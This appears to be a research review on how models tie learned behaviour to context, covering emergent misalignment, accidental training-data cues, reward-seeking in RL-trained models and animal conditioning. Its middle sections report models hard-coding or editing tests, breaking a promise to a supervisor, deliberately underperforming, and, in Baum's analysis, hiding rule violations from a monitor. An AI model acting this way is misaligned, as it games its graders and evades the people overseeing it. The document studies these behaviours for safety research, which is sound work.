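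Recontextualisation, a related method, changes the instructions between producing an answer and training on it. Dubiński and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues sampled answers under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. This taught the model to behave well even when misbehaviour was permitted. The method may work by making a good answer more surprising, so that the model learns more from it, whereas inoculation reduces learning from a bad answer by making it less surprising.

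Wichers and colleagues cite Azarbal and colleagues' reinforcement learning results as evidence that changing prompts in this way can reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Irrelevant prompts may matter here too, since a reader of Riché and Warncke's post reported similar effects from such prompts in a couple of recontextualisation experiments.

### Accidental cues in released models

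In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately linked context to behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for links that developers created by accident. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate collections, each with its own purpose and often its own style. A model can learn to use a collection's style as a cue for the behaviour that collection teaches.

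The researchers built a program that searches for ordinary requests that produce an out-of-place response. It found examples in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 models, all from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. Small changes in wording could have a large effect on the response. The model answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Because the program searches for failures, its results don't show how often users encounter them.

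The developers of these models haven't released their training data, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose data is public. They traced several behaviours to particular cues:

| Cue in the request | Behaviour it triggered | Likely source in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Unrequested computer code | About 85% of uses of "elucidate" came from one coding collection |
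| Mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting format | Code that relied on a tool the model didn't have | One maths collection combined LaTeX with that tool |
| "When did X invent Y?" | Denying that X invented Y, even when true | About 250 examples that corrected false claims in this form |
| A maths problem in two numbered parts | Ending with "I hope it is correct" | The phrase followed 93% of such problems |

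These cues can affect how well a model appears to perform. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the missing tool 50% more often and got fewer answers right. They also rewrote logic questions in the style of a collection that called for short answers. The model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, was hardly affected.

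To test whether the data caused these behaviours, Murray and colleagues trained models on altered versions of it. Models trained without any examples of "I hope it is correct" never used the phrase. Adding two-part problems without the phrase also made it less common. When asked about inventors, models denied fewer true claims if the researchers had removed examples of false claims or added examples of true ones, and they still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the whole collection that taught the model to challenge users reduced wrong denials further, so separate collections can reinforce each other.

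Tülu 3 went through preference training and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. Some accidental behaviours grew stronger during these stages and others weakened, but they generally persisted. They also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Murray and colleagues also found that unrelated text before a question weakened the model's habit of denying true claims. Even after ten examples of itself correcting false claims, the model was less likely to deny a true claim than when it saw the question alone. The training examples had been short questions with nothing before them, so the researchers suggest that a longer conversation is less like the context in which the model learned the habit. This resembles discounting in an unfamiliar setting, except that a habit learned from examples weakens rather than the pursuit of a reward.

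### Why narrow lessons spread

Models easily tie behaviour to a cue, so a model trained only on insecure code could have learned to write insecure code and nothing else. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues studied why emergent misalignment occurs instead. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, they found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. Mai and Kaczér summarise the finding by saying that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one.

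Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to look for narrower solutions that fit the data equally well but leave the model better aligned in general. They found no strong examples, which agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, although other changes to training might still succeed.

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing benign data into the training data made misalignment depend on a cue but did not confine it to code. When the cue was present, the models still misbehaved on many subjects. Misalignment was partly conditional even without benign data. In the original work on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on standard prompts and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled code.

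One likely reason for the broad default is that the model already has internal features for something like a malicious character before fine-tuning. Such a feature would help predict every bad answer in the dataset, so it could gain strength faster than a more specific one, much as a salient colour did in the linear agent. The ordinary examples in ContextLift make the broad behaviour fit the data worse, so the model can still keep the narrow task while losing much of the broader bad behaviour.

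Models can also carry behaviour into the wrong context when none of the training examples are bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in their own context, such as choosing animals by sex when breeding livestock. The models then made more unfair recommendations about people. The share of their answers about gender equality that were misaligned rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before training to between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards. Training on advice to share research data similarly led to bad advice about users' private data.

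This misalignment mostly stayed within the related subject, and the rate on the standard questions for emergent misalignment never exceeded 2%. General safety examples didn't reliably prevent it, but good answers from the affected subject did. The models had represented the two subjects similarly before training, so fine-tuning on one shifted their responses to both. Here the models would have needed more conditionalisation, because the right behaviour differed between contexts and the training data covered only one.

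It is still uncertain how far these findings extend. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reasons for broad generalisation as contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, models could become misaligned repeatedly. An experiment on how learned behaviour generalises can therefore end up measuring the response to an accidental cue, much as Murray and colleagues found in released models.

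## Reward-seeking in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuning experiments with language models tied behaviour to the prompt's wording or format. Reinforcement learning adds another possible cue, the grader, the process that scores the model's answers. A model that can work out what the grader checks for could base its behaviour on that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition includes graders outside training, such as a monitor that checks the model's work during deployment. It applies whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. It excludes the case Turner described, in which a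 model reliably earns reward without representing it.

### Why training doesn't reveal it

Suppose a developer wants honest answers and the grader rewards them. A model that does what the developer intends and a model that does what the grader rewards will both answer honestly and earn the same reward. The same problem arose with the coin and the right-hand wall, but there the designers could fix it by moving the coin in some training levels.

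This remedy doesn't work against a competent reward-seeker. If the developers add new situations and grade them correctly, the reward-seeker can work out what the grader rewards there too. If they grade some of those situations wrongly, it gets more reward than a model that does what they intended. More varied training may even favour reward-seeking, as the selection models predict.

Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking by what the model does and reward-seeking by the reasoning that leads to it. Either can occur without the other:

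| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model hard-codes the answers to some tests because it concludes that this will score more | A model considers hard-coding the answers but expects a grader to catch it, so it solves the problem |
| **No reward-seeking** | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles because this earned points in training | A model solves the problem without considering its score |

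Both models in the right-hand column behave well in training. They could behave differently if they came to believe that nobody was checking, or that the grader was easy to fool.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training). On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. However, written reasoning can leave out beliefs that affect a model's actions, and it often doesn't match those actions.

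### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can backfire. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model sometimes treated the contrast between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, including style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. The documents described what the grader or some other authority preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the fine-tuned models couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Most of the preferences concerned programming style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

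Changing a model's beliefs about one authority at a time did not work. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European Union law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. A model whose goal was to help users might similarly infer users' preferences from the grader's.

The final method therefore gives two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers in style A, the measurement is

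gap = logit R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − logit R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the function σ in the coin example. A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a style is very rare or very common. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% is only four percentage points but multiplies the odds by about five.

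To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for only two copies. The copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The researchers blame that copy's training rather than the method, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Training did move the copy towards users, so the method may be better at detecting changes in a model than at ranking authorities.

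### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that developed o3's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned models, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. They then tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether it was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

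In a further experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds between each pair of rates.

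| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewarded finishing did little to make it less honest. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect. It then nearly always kept its promise, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model faced pressure to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

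These results come from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might remove this kind of reasoning or only hide it. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning thought that later training had definitely not removed all of it, and that the biggest open question was how much of it the training had only masked.

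### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning by editing test files, because the training rewarded any program that passed its tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python problems in which the models chose between two ways of building a list. The shift towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three rival authorities, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

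The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that behaviour. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi, which fits the difference in size. The comparison is still rough because all the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which Kimi has less reason to treat as its own.

### Whether reward-seeking depends on context

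Højmark and colleagues state that reward-seeking can depend on context. For example, a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in agentic tasks (those that involve a series of actions) because these tasks resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

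They tested coding tasks and a few dilemmas about honesty but not ordinary chat, so their data neither confirm nor rule out this example. They chose coding partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. The results establish that some models seek reward in such tasks, but can't show how far the tendency extends.

The o3 gap rose clearly on short Python problems and on the task with the broken promise, but the rise was smaller and less certain on ordinary agentic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Those settings may draw out less reward-seeking, or the models may not have recalled the documents there, which the researchers found was a common problem even when the models could answer direct questions about them. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. Still, the result on the agentic exercises is a reason not to assume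 that reward-seeking is always stronger in agentic work.

Even a clear difference between settings would have two possible explanations. A model might think about graders only in some contexts, which would make its pursuit of reward context-dependent. Or it might try to please a grader everywhere but expect different graders to reward different things. Its goal would then be general, and only its predictions about reward would change with the setting. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the same team, describes this second possibility and points out that alignment training on one kind of task would then be unlikely to carry over to another. If the model expected no grader, it would have no reason to keep up the behaviour that graders had rewarded.

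Contrastive beliefs could help separate these explanations, but the chat tests would need their own documents. The existing documents describe a grader of code, so even a model that seeks reward in every context might ignore them in a conversation about holidays. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a chat grader prefers short paragraphs while users prefer lists, teach a second copy the reverse, and check that both recall this during conversations. If the gap in behaviour between contrasting copies was close to zero in chat but large in code, reward-seeking would depend on context. Large gaps in both would suggest that the model pursues approval from whichever grader it expects.

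### The attempt on Olmo 3

vigji, who found no rise in reward-seeking in Olmo 3, ran the test in December 2026 during a training course in AI safety. Olmo 3 suits such a test because its developers document its training thoroughly and have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

The two studies used the same basic method but differed in the models they used and how they trained them. Højmark and colleagues had four checkpoints from a single run at a leading company, and retrained all the parameters of each. The Olmo study compared models from before and after the reinforcement learning stage, and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Olmo had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before that stage, so its starting point may have differed from the early o3 checkpoint.

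One possible explanation is that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short, or gave it too little reason to think about graders. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, from Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the length of training matters. It compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 mentioned about twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. But recognising a test is different from trying to please its grader, so repeating the belief experiment on Olmo 3.1 would help test this explanation.

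The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup is poor. Too little training on the documents leads to weak recall, while too much can make a model produce document-like text in the middle of a task. Models may also misunderstand what they are taught. When the team taught Kimi that a high benchmark score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities, Kimi sometimes concluded that the developers had already erased them and deliberately did badly.

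A null result would be stronger evidence if researchers could use the same documents to detect the preference in a copy of Olmo trained to please its grader. For now, the Olmo study is a reason not to assume that every course of reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the finding about o3, a different model with a different training run.

### Training on beneficial traits

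Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that developers want. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model at OpenAI on invented conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. In a good answer, the model plainly withdraws the claim and does not invent another source.

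These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. On new conversations of the same type, the model trained with the trait data scored 0.607 on average, and the comparison model scored 0.406.

The researchers then used 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across the evaluations. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The behaviour therefore transferred widely. The effect appears weaker than on the original type of conversation, where the gain was 20 points, but this comparison is rough because the evaluations use different scales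 and some left less room for improvement.

Overlap between the training conversations and the evaluations could explain some of this, so Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, all the trait data concerned health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on code. In the other, they left out conversations about health and science, and the model still improved across a set of health and mental-health evaluations. A model that had tied these traits to the subject of its training conversations would not have improved in these tests.

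The model might have become more honest in general, or it might have learned that graders like honesty. Most evaluations resemble tests, so a model that had learned only what graders like could also do well on them. The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and kept more of its good behaviour after fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. These results make it less likely that the model learned only an easily removed habit, but the researchers say that they haven't isolated the cause. Teaching copies of such a model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward honesty would test the two explanations directly.

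In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with open data, including improvement in fields left out of training, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their invented conversations were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. How far trait training transfers may depend on the model and the data.

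### Matching strategies to problems

Reinforcement learning can produce broad transfer, but it can also teach a model to use different strategies in different situations. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed this in *Select and Improve* with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave it arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around after 10, so that 10 + 4 gives 3, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that it couldn't rely on arithmetic it already knew.

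In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of steps to a known number, while in inversion problems it was given the steps and the result and had to find the starting number. Either type can be solved by reasoning forwards through the steps or backwards from the end, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. For instance, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, backward reasoning subtracts 1 to get 2, then subtracts 3 and wraps around to get 10.

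The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on problems with two to five steps. One model learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three reached about 80% accuracy overall. The forward-only model solved nearly all the evaluation problems and 60–65% of the inversion problems. The model with both strategies used the wrong one half the time.

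The models' performance then diverged during reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model with both strategies reached at least 95%. It had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Most of its improvement came from choosing between the strategies, though it also got better at carrying them out. None of the models developed a new strategy during reinforcement learning.

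This conditionalisation improves performance. Rewarding correct answers was enough to produce it, without labelling the problems or rewarding a particular strategy, because each strategy did better on one type of problem. The model kept both strategies even when evaluation problems made up 90% of the training set, and it used forward reasoning about 90% of the time. Counting strategies alone would have suggested that forward reasoning had replaced the other strategy, when the model was still choosing by problem type.

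The arithmetic experiment concerned methods of solving a problem rather than goals. A larger model might similarly choose between doing a task as intended and working out what the grader rewards, if it already had both habits and each earned more reward in certain kinds of environment. Such a model would seek reward in some contexts and not in others. The experiment makes this plausible, but it used one small model and problem types that were easy to tell apart.

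### Following rules only in alignment training

For safety rules, the strategy that earns more reward may depend on the kind of training. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a rule. The monitor misses some violations. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its writers intended.

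Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing its mission, and succeeds 50% of the time if it follows a rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Each detected violation reduces the reward by 2. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average, and following it earns 0.5. If the agent learns to hide violations so that the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rule earns 0.7, so training now favours the violation even though the rule and the penalty are unchanged. This is why Baum expects that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that better monitors help without removing the underlying incentive.

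Separate alignment training might not solve the problem. If the agent can tell this training from ordinary task training, it can learn to respect rules in the first and break them in the second, much as the linear coin agent came to rely on room colour. Such an agent could explain a safety rule correctly when asked and still ignore it during a task.

Baum's argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often this happens. It holds only if the agent can distinguish the two kinds of training, and there is some evidence that models can make similar distinctions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. They also cite an earlier study in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

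The beneficial-trait experiments suggest one way to make it harder for a model to distinguish alignment training from ordinary training. Jagadeesh and colleagues used health conversations that were similar to the health data in ordinary training and differed mainly in what the grader rewarded. The model therefore had fewer cues for treating them as a special case, which may have helped its behaviour to spread. A fair test would repeat the training with the same conversations and rewards but add an obvious marker, such as a fixed opening sentence, to every conversation. If the improvement on other evaluations shrank, then alignment training generalises poorly partly because models can recognise it.

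## How animals and people treat rewards in new contexts

Researchers often study how learning carries over between settings by training a rat in one chamber and testing it in another with a different smell, wall pattern and floor. These features are the context. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal such as a tone predicts food whatever the rat does. In operant conditioning, the rat has to act to get the food, for instance by pressing a lever.

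### The Rescorla-Wagner rule and blocking

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from an outcome only to the extent that it surprises them. On each trial, every cue i that is present changes in strength by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how strongly cue i predicts the outcome, αᵢ is the cue's salience, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support, or zero if the outcome doesn't occur, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The difference λ − ΣV is the prediction error. All the cues present share this error, so they compete. The context is treated as one of these cues.

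Suppose a rat hears a tone before food in chamber A until it fully expects the food. If λ is 1 and the tone and chamber are equally salient, each ends with a strength of 0.5. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The combined strength is already 1, so there is no prediction error and the light gains no strength, even though food always follows it. This effect is called blocking, and latent policy gradients also produce it. Without the earlier training, the tone, light and chamber would each have reached 0.33.

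Adding the light in a new chamber, B, weakens the blocking. The tone has a strength of 0.5 and B has none, which leaves an error of 0.5. The tone, the light and B share this error equally, so the light gains 0.17.

These figures leave out the time the rat spends in the chamber between tones, when no food comes. If that time counts as unrewarded trials with the chamber alone, A's strength falls to zero and the tone's rises to 1. The rule then predicts the rat will respond to the tone as strongly in B as in A, instead of half as strongly.

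### Pearce's configural theory

In John Pearce's configural theory, an animal learns about the whole pattern of cues, such as "tone in A", instead of adding up the parts. What it learns about one pattern carries over to a new one in proportion to their similarity. Similarity is the fraction of the old pattern's features that appear in the new one, multiplied by the fraction of the new pattern's features that appear in the old one. "Tone in A" and "tone in B" share one of their two features, so their similarity is ½ × ½ = ¼. If the time between tones is ignored, a rat that fully expected food after the tone in A would respond a quarter as strongly in B, compared with half as strongly under the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

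The configural theory can also account for combinations that a sum of separate cues can't, such as a tone that predicts food only in context A and a light that predicts it only in context B.

### Renewal after extinction

When a rat has learned to expect food after a tone and the food stops coming, its response to the tone fades. Psychologists call this extinction. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, enough unrewarded tones with enough time between them would reduce the tone's association with food to zero and erase the original learning. But the response can return when the rat leaves the place where it stopped responding, an effect called renewal. The review *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* concludes that extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds new learning that depends heavily on context.

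*Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this also applies to rewarded actions. Over five daily sessions, rats pressed a lever for food pellets, which became available every 30 seconds on average. They then had four extinction sessions, without food. The researchers then tested each rat without food for ten minutes in the extinction chamber and ten minutes in another one. The letters in the table give the chambers for training, extinction and the test outside the extinction chamber, in that order.

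| Design | Pressing compared with the extinction chamber | Rats that pressed more |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | More than ten times as much | 16 of 16 |
| AAB | 67% more | 16 of 16 |
| ABC | Significantly more | 15 of 16 |

Tripling the number of extinction sessions didn't noticeably weaken renewal in the AAB design. Extra time in chamber A without the lever made no difference to renewal in the ABA design, so a simple association between that chamber and food probably wasn't the main cause of the renewal.

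The AAB result is evidence against a general reluctance to pursue rewards in unfamiliar places. The rats had visited chamber B only once, to eat free pellets, yet they pressed more there than in the chamber they knew well. The effect may depend on that earlier visit. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* used signals for alcohol or sugar, and reports renewal in 19 of 23 rats returned to the training chamber but none in the AAB design. It notes that the laboratory that had found AAB renewal of lever pressing had fed its rats in B beforehand.

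Bouton and colleagues argue that a configural theory can explain ABA renewal but not AAB or ABC renewal. In AAB, training and extinction involve the same pattern, so extinction returns its strength to zero and leaves nothing to carry over to B. Their argument is less decisive for ABC. Extinction in B has to cancel only the quarter of the strength that carried over from A, and Pearce's similarity rule would still leave about 19% of the original strength in C.

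### Why rewarded actions weaken elsewhere

Initial learning usually depends less on context than extinction does. Bouton, Todd and León, in *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior*, review many Pavlovian experiments in which a trained signal worked almost as well in a new chamber as in the original one. One explanation is that when food stops following a tone that used to predict it, the surprise makes the rat pay more attention to its surroundings, and what it learns next becomes tied to them.

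Rewarded actions are an exception, because they often weaken in a new chamber even before extinction. To find out why, the researchers trained 32 rats to press a lever or pull a chain during a 30-second signal in chamber A. Four groups of eight had different experiences in chamber B. The researchers then tested the original signal and action in both chambers, without food. The falls in the table are estimated from the published test statistics and include only responses above the rate just before the signal.

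| Earlier experience in chamber B | Fall in responses per signal, from A to B |
|---|---|
| Time there, with no food | About 11 |
| Free food during another signal | About 6 |
| Food for a different action during another signal | About 9 |
| Food for the same action during another signal | No reliable fall |

The action transferred to B only when it had already earned food there. Unfamiliarity with B can't explain the fall in the first row, because those rats had spent as much time in B as in A. A lack of food in B can't explain it either, because the next two groups received food there.

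A further experiment changed the action and the signal separately. Responding hardly changed when B had the same action but a different signal, but it fell by about 8 responses per signal when B had the same signal but a different action. Responding still fell in another experiment that rewarded every response, which should have kept surprise low, and moved the original lever or chain to the new chamber for half the rats.

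A weaker tendency to act fits these results better than a lower value for the food does, even though they look like discounting. The results don't rule out an extra effect of unfamiliarity, since the experiment that equalised time in the two chambers had no group for which chamber B was new.

The effect may also depend on whether the action has become a habit. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal stops doing it once the reward loses its appeal, and a habit if the animal carries on. In *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, Steinfeld (2019) concludes that habits are especially tied to context, while goal-directed actions can transfer to new contexts. In one experiment, leaving the chamber where a behaviour had become habitual was enough to make it goal-directed again.

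### Deciding whether a situation has a new cause

Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), offer another explanation for why extinction is so tied to context. In their theory, an animal groups its experiences by latent causes, hidden conditions that make certain signals, places and outcomes occur together. On each trial it judges whether an old cause is at work or a new one. Before it takes the details of the trial into account, the probabilities are

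P(old cause k) = Nₖ / (t + α)

P(new cause) = α / (t + α)

Here t is the number of trials so far, Nₖ is the number of those trials that the animal has assigned to cause k, and α sets how readily the animal infers new causes. The animal then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each cause predicts what it observes.

With α = 0.1, as in most of the simulations, a rat that has had 20 rewarded trials in chamber A initially assigns a 0.5% probability to the next trial having a new cause. If the tone then sounds and no food follows, this probability rises to 18% in chamber B but only 1% in A. A change of place therefore makes the rat more likely to treat the missing food as a separate situation instead of revising what it already learned.

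The next table applies the same formulas to a learner that has assigned all its rewarded trials to one cause and all its unrewarded trials to another. Each number is the learner's probability of food after the tone.

| Earlier trials | Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with food in A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, then 50 without food in B | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

After the first stage, the learner has only one well-supported cause, so a new chamber hardly changes what it expects. After extinction it has two, and the chamber helps determine which applies. In this model, the expectation in C is lower mainly because the learner knows the tone sometimes goes unrewarded, and very little because C is new. If C were strange enough to suggest a new cause, the learner would fall back on its prior expectation, which is 0.5 here and could be higher or lower than what it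 learned before.

The theory also predicts that extinction lasts longer if conditions change too gradually to suggest a new cause. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a test of this using a tone that had predicted shocks. When the researchers slowly made the shocks less frequent, the fear didn't come back later. It did come back after ordinary extinction and after a procedure in which the shocks became more frequent.

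With α set to zero, the model can't infer new causes and shows no renewal. Gershman and colleagues compare this with rats younger than about 22 days and rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, although some studies found renewal despite such damage. More recently, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reported a form of extinction that appears to erase a memory and that latent-cause models don't explain.

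The model covers responses to signals but not actions such as lever pressing. Applying the first row of the table directly to lever pressing would wrongly predict almost no loss in a new chamber.

### Values that depend on the alternatives

In studies of people, the context is often the set of rewards available. In *Context-dependent outcome encoding in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Lebreton argue that people learn an outcome's value relative to the alternatives rather than its absolute value. This may be efficient within one context, but it makes the learned values misleading in another.

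*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* describes an experiment in which 561 people in several countries learned by trial and error to choose between two options worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average, and between two others worth 0.75 and 0.25. They chose the better option about 80% of the time in both pairs, although the difference in value was ten times as large in the first. The researchers then offered new pairings, including the 2.5-point option against the 0.75-point one.

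A learner that subtracts the average of each pair would value the 2.5-point option at −2.5, because it was the worse of a rich pair, and the 0.75-point option at +0.25. It would then choose the 0.75-point option, which pays less than a third as much. People did tend to make this mistake. But subtracting an average doesn't explain why they learned both pairs equally well, because the gap between the options would still be ten times as large in the rich pair. People may also rescale values to fit the range on offer. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports support for this from six experiments, in which people learned similar values for options from narrow and wide ranges.

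The bias also appears between equally rewarding options. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred the option they had previously seen beside a poor one. The preference faded as people experienced the new pairing, but in one of two experiments some of it remained late in the test, and the other showed a weaker trend. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about 65% of participants showed a similar preference on their first choice.

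When people choose between options they learned about in separate pairs, they carry over a value from the old context that may be too high or too low, depending on what the option appeared with. Novelty can't explain their preferences, because the new pairing is equally new for both options. People may also repeat familiar actions. They have chosen the better option in a poor pair many times, and *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* argues that repetition itself contributes to the bias.

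Expectations about a context can also change how people treat the same amount of money. In *Learning Contextual Reward Expectations for Value Adaptation*, Rigoli, Chew and colleagues (2018) repeatedly offered 25 people a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of double or nothing. The sure sums were £1, £3 or £5 in one context and £3, £5 or £7 in the other. The contexts alternated every five trials, with green text in one and orange in the other, but nobody told the participants what the colours meant.

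The researchers modelled the expected amount r̄ with a rule like Rescorla and Wagner's for a single cue:

r̄ₜ₊₁ = r̄ₜ + η(Rₜ − r̄ₜ)

Here Rₜ is the average payoff on offer in trial t and η is the learning rate. For someone who has learned the averages, £5 is £2 above expectation in the first context and exactly as expected in the second. Participants learned to use the colours to set these expectations. People who liked to gamble for large sums gambled more when a sum was large for its context, and those who preferred to gamble for small sums gambled more when it was small for its context. In a separate experiment without colour cues, people learned an average from recent trials.

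This experiment shows that the same reward can affect choice differently when only the expectations around it have changed. It doesn't test discounting in a new context, because both contexts became familiar.

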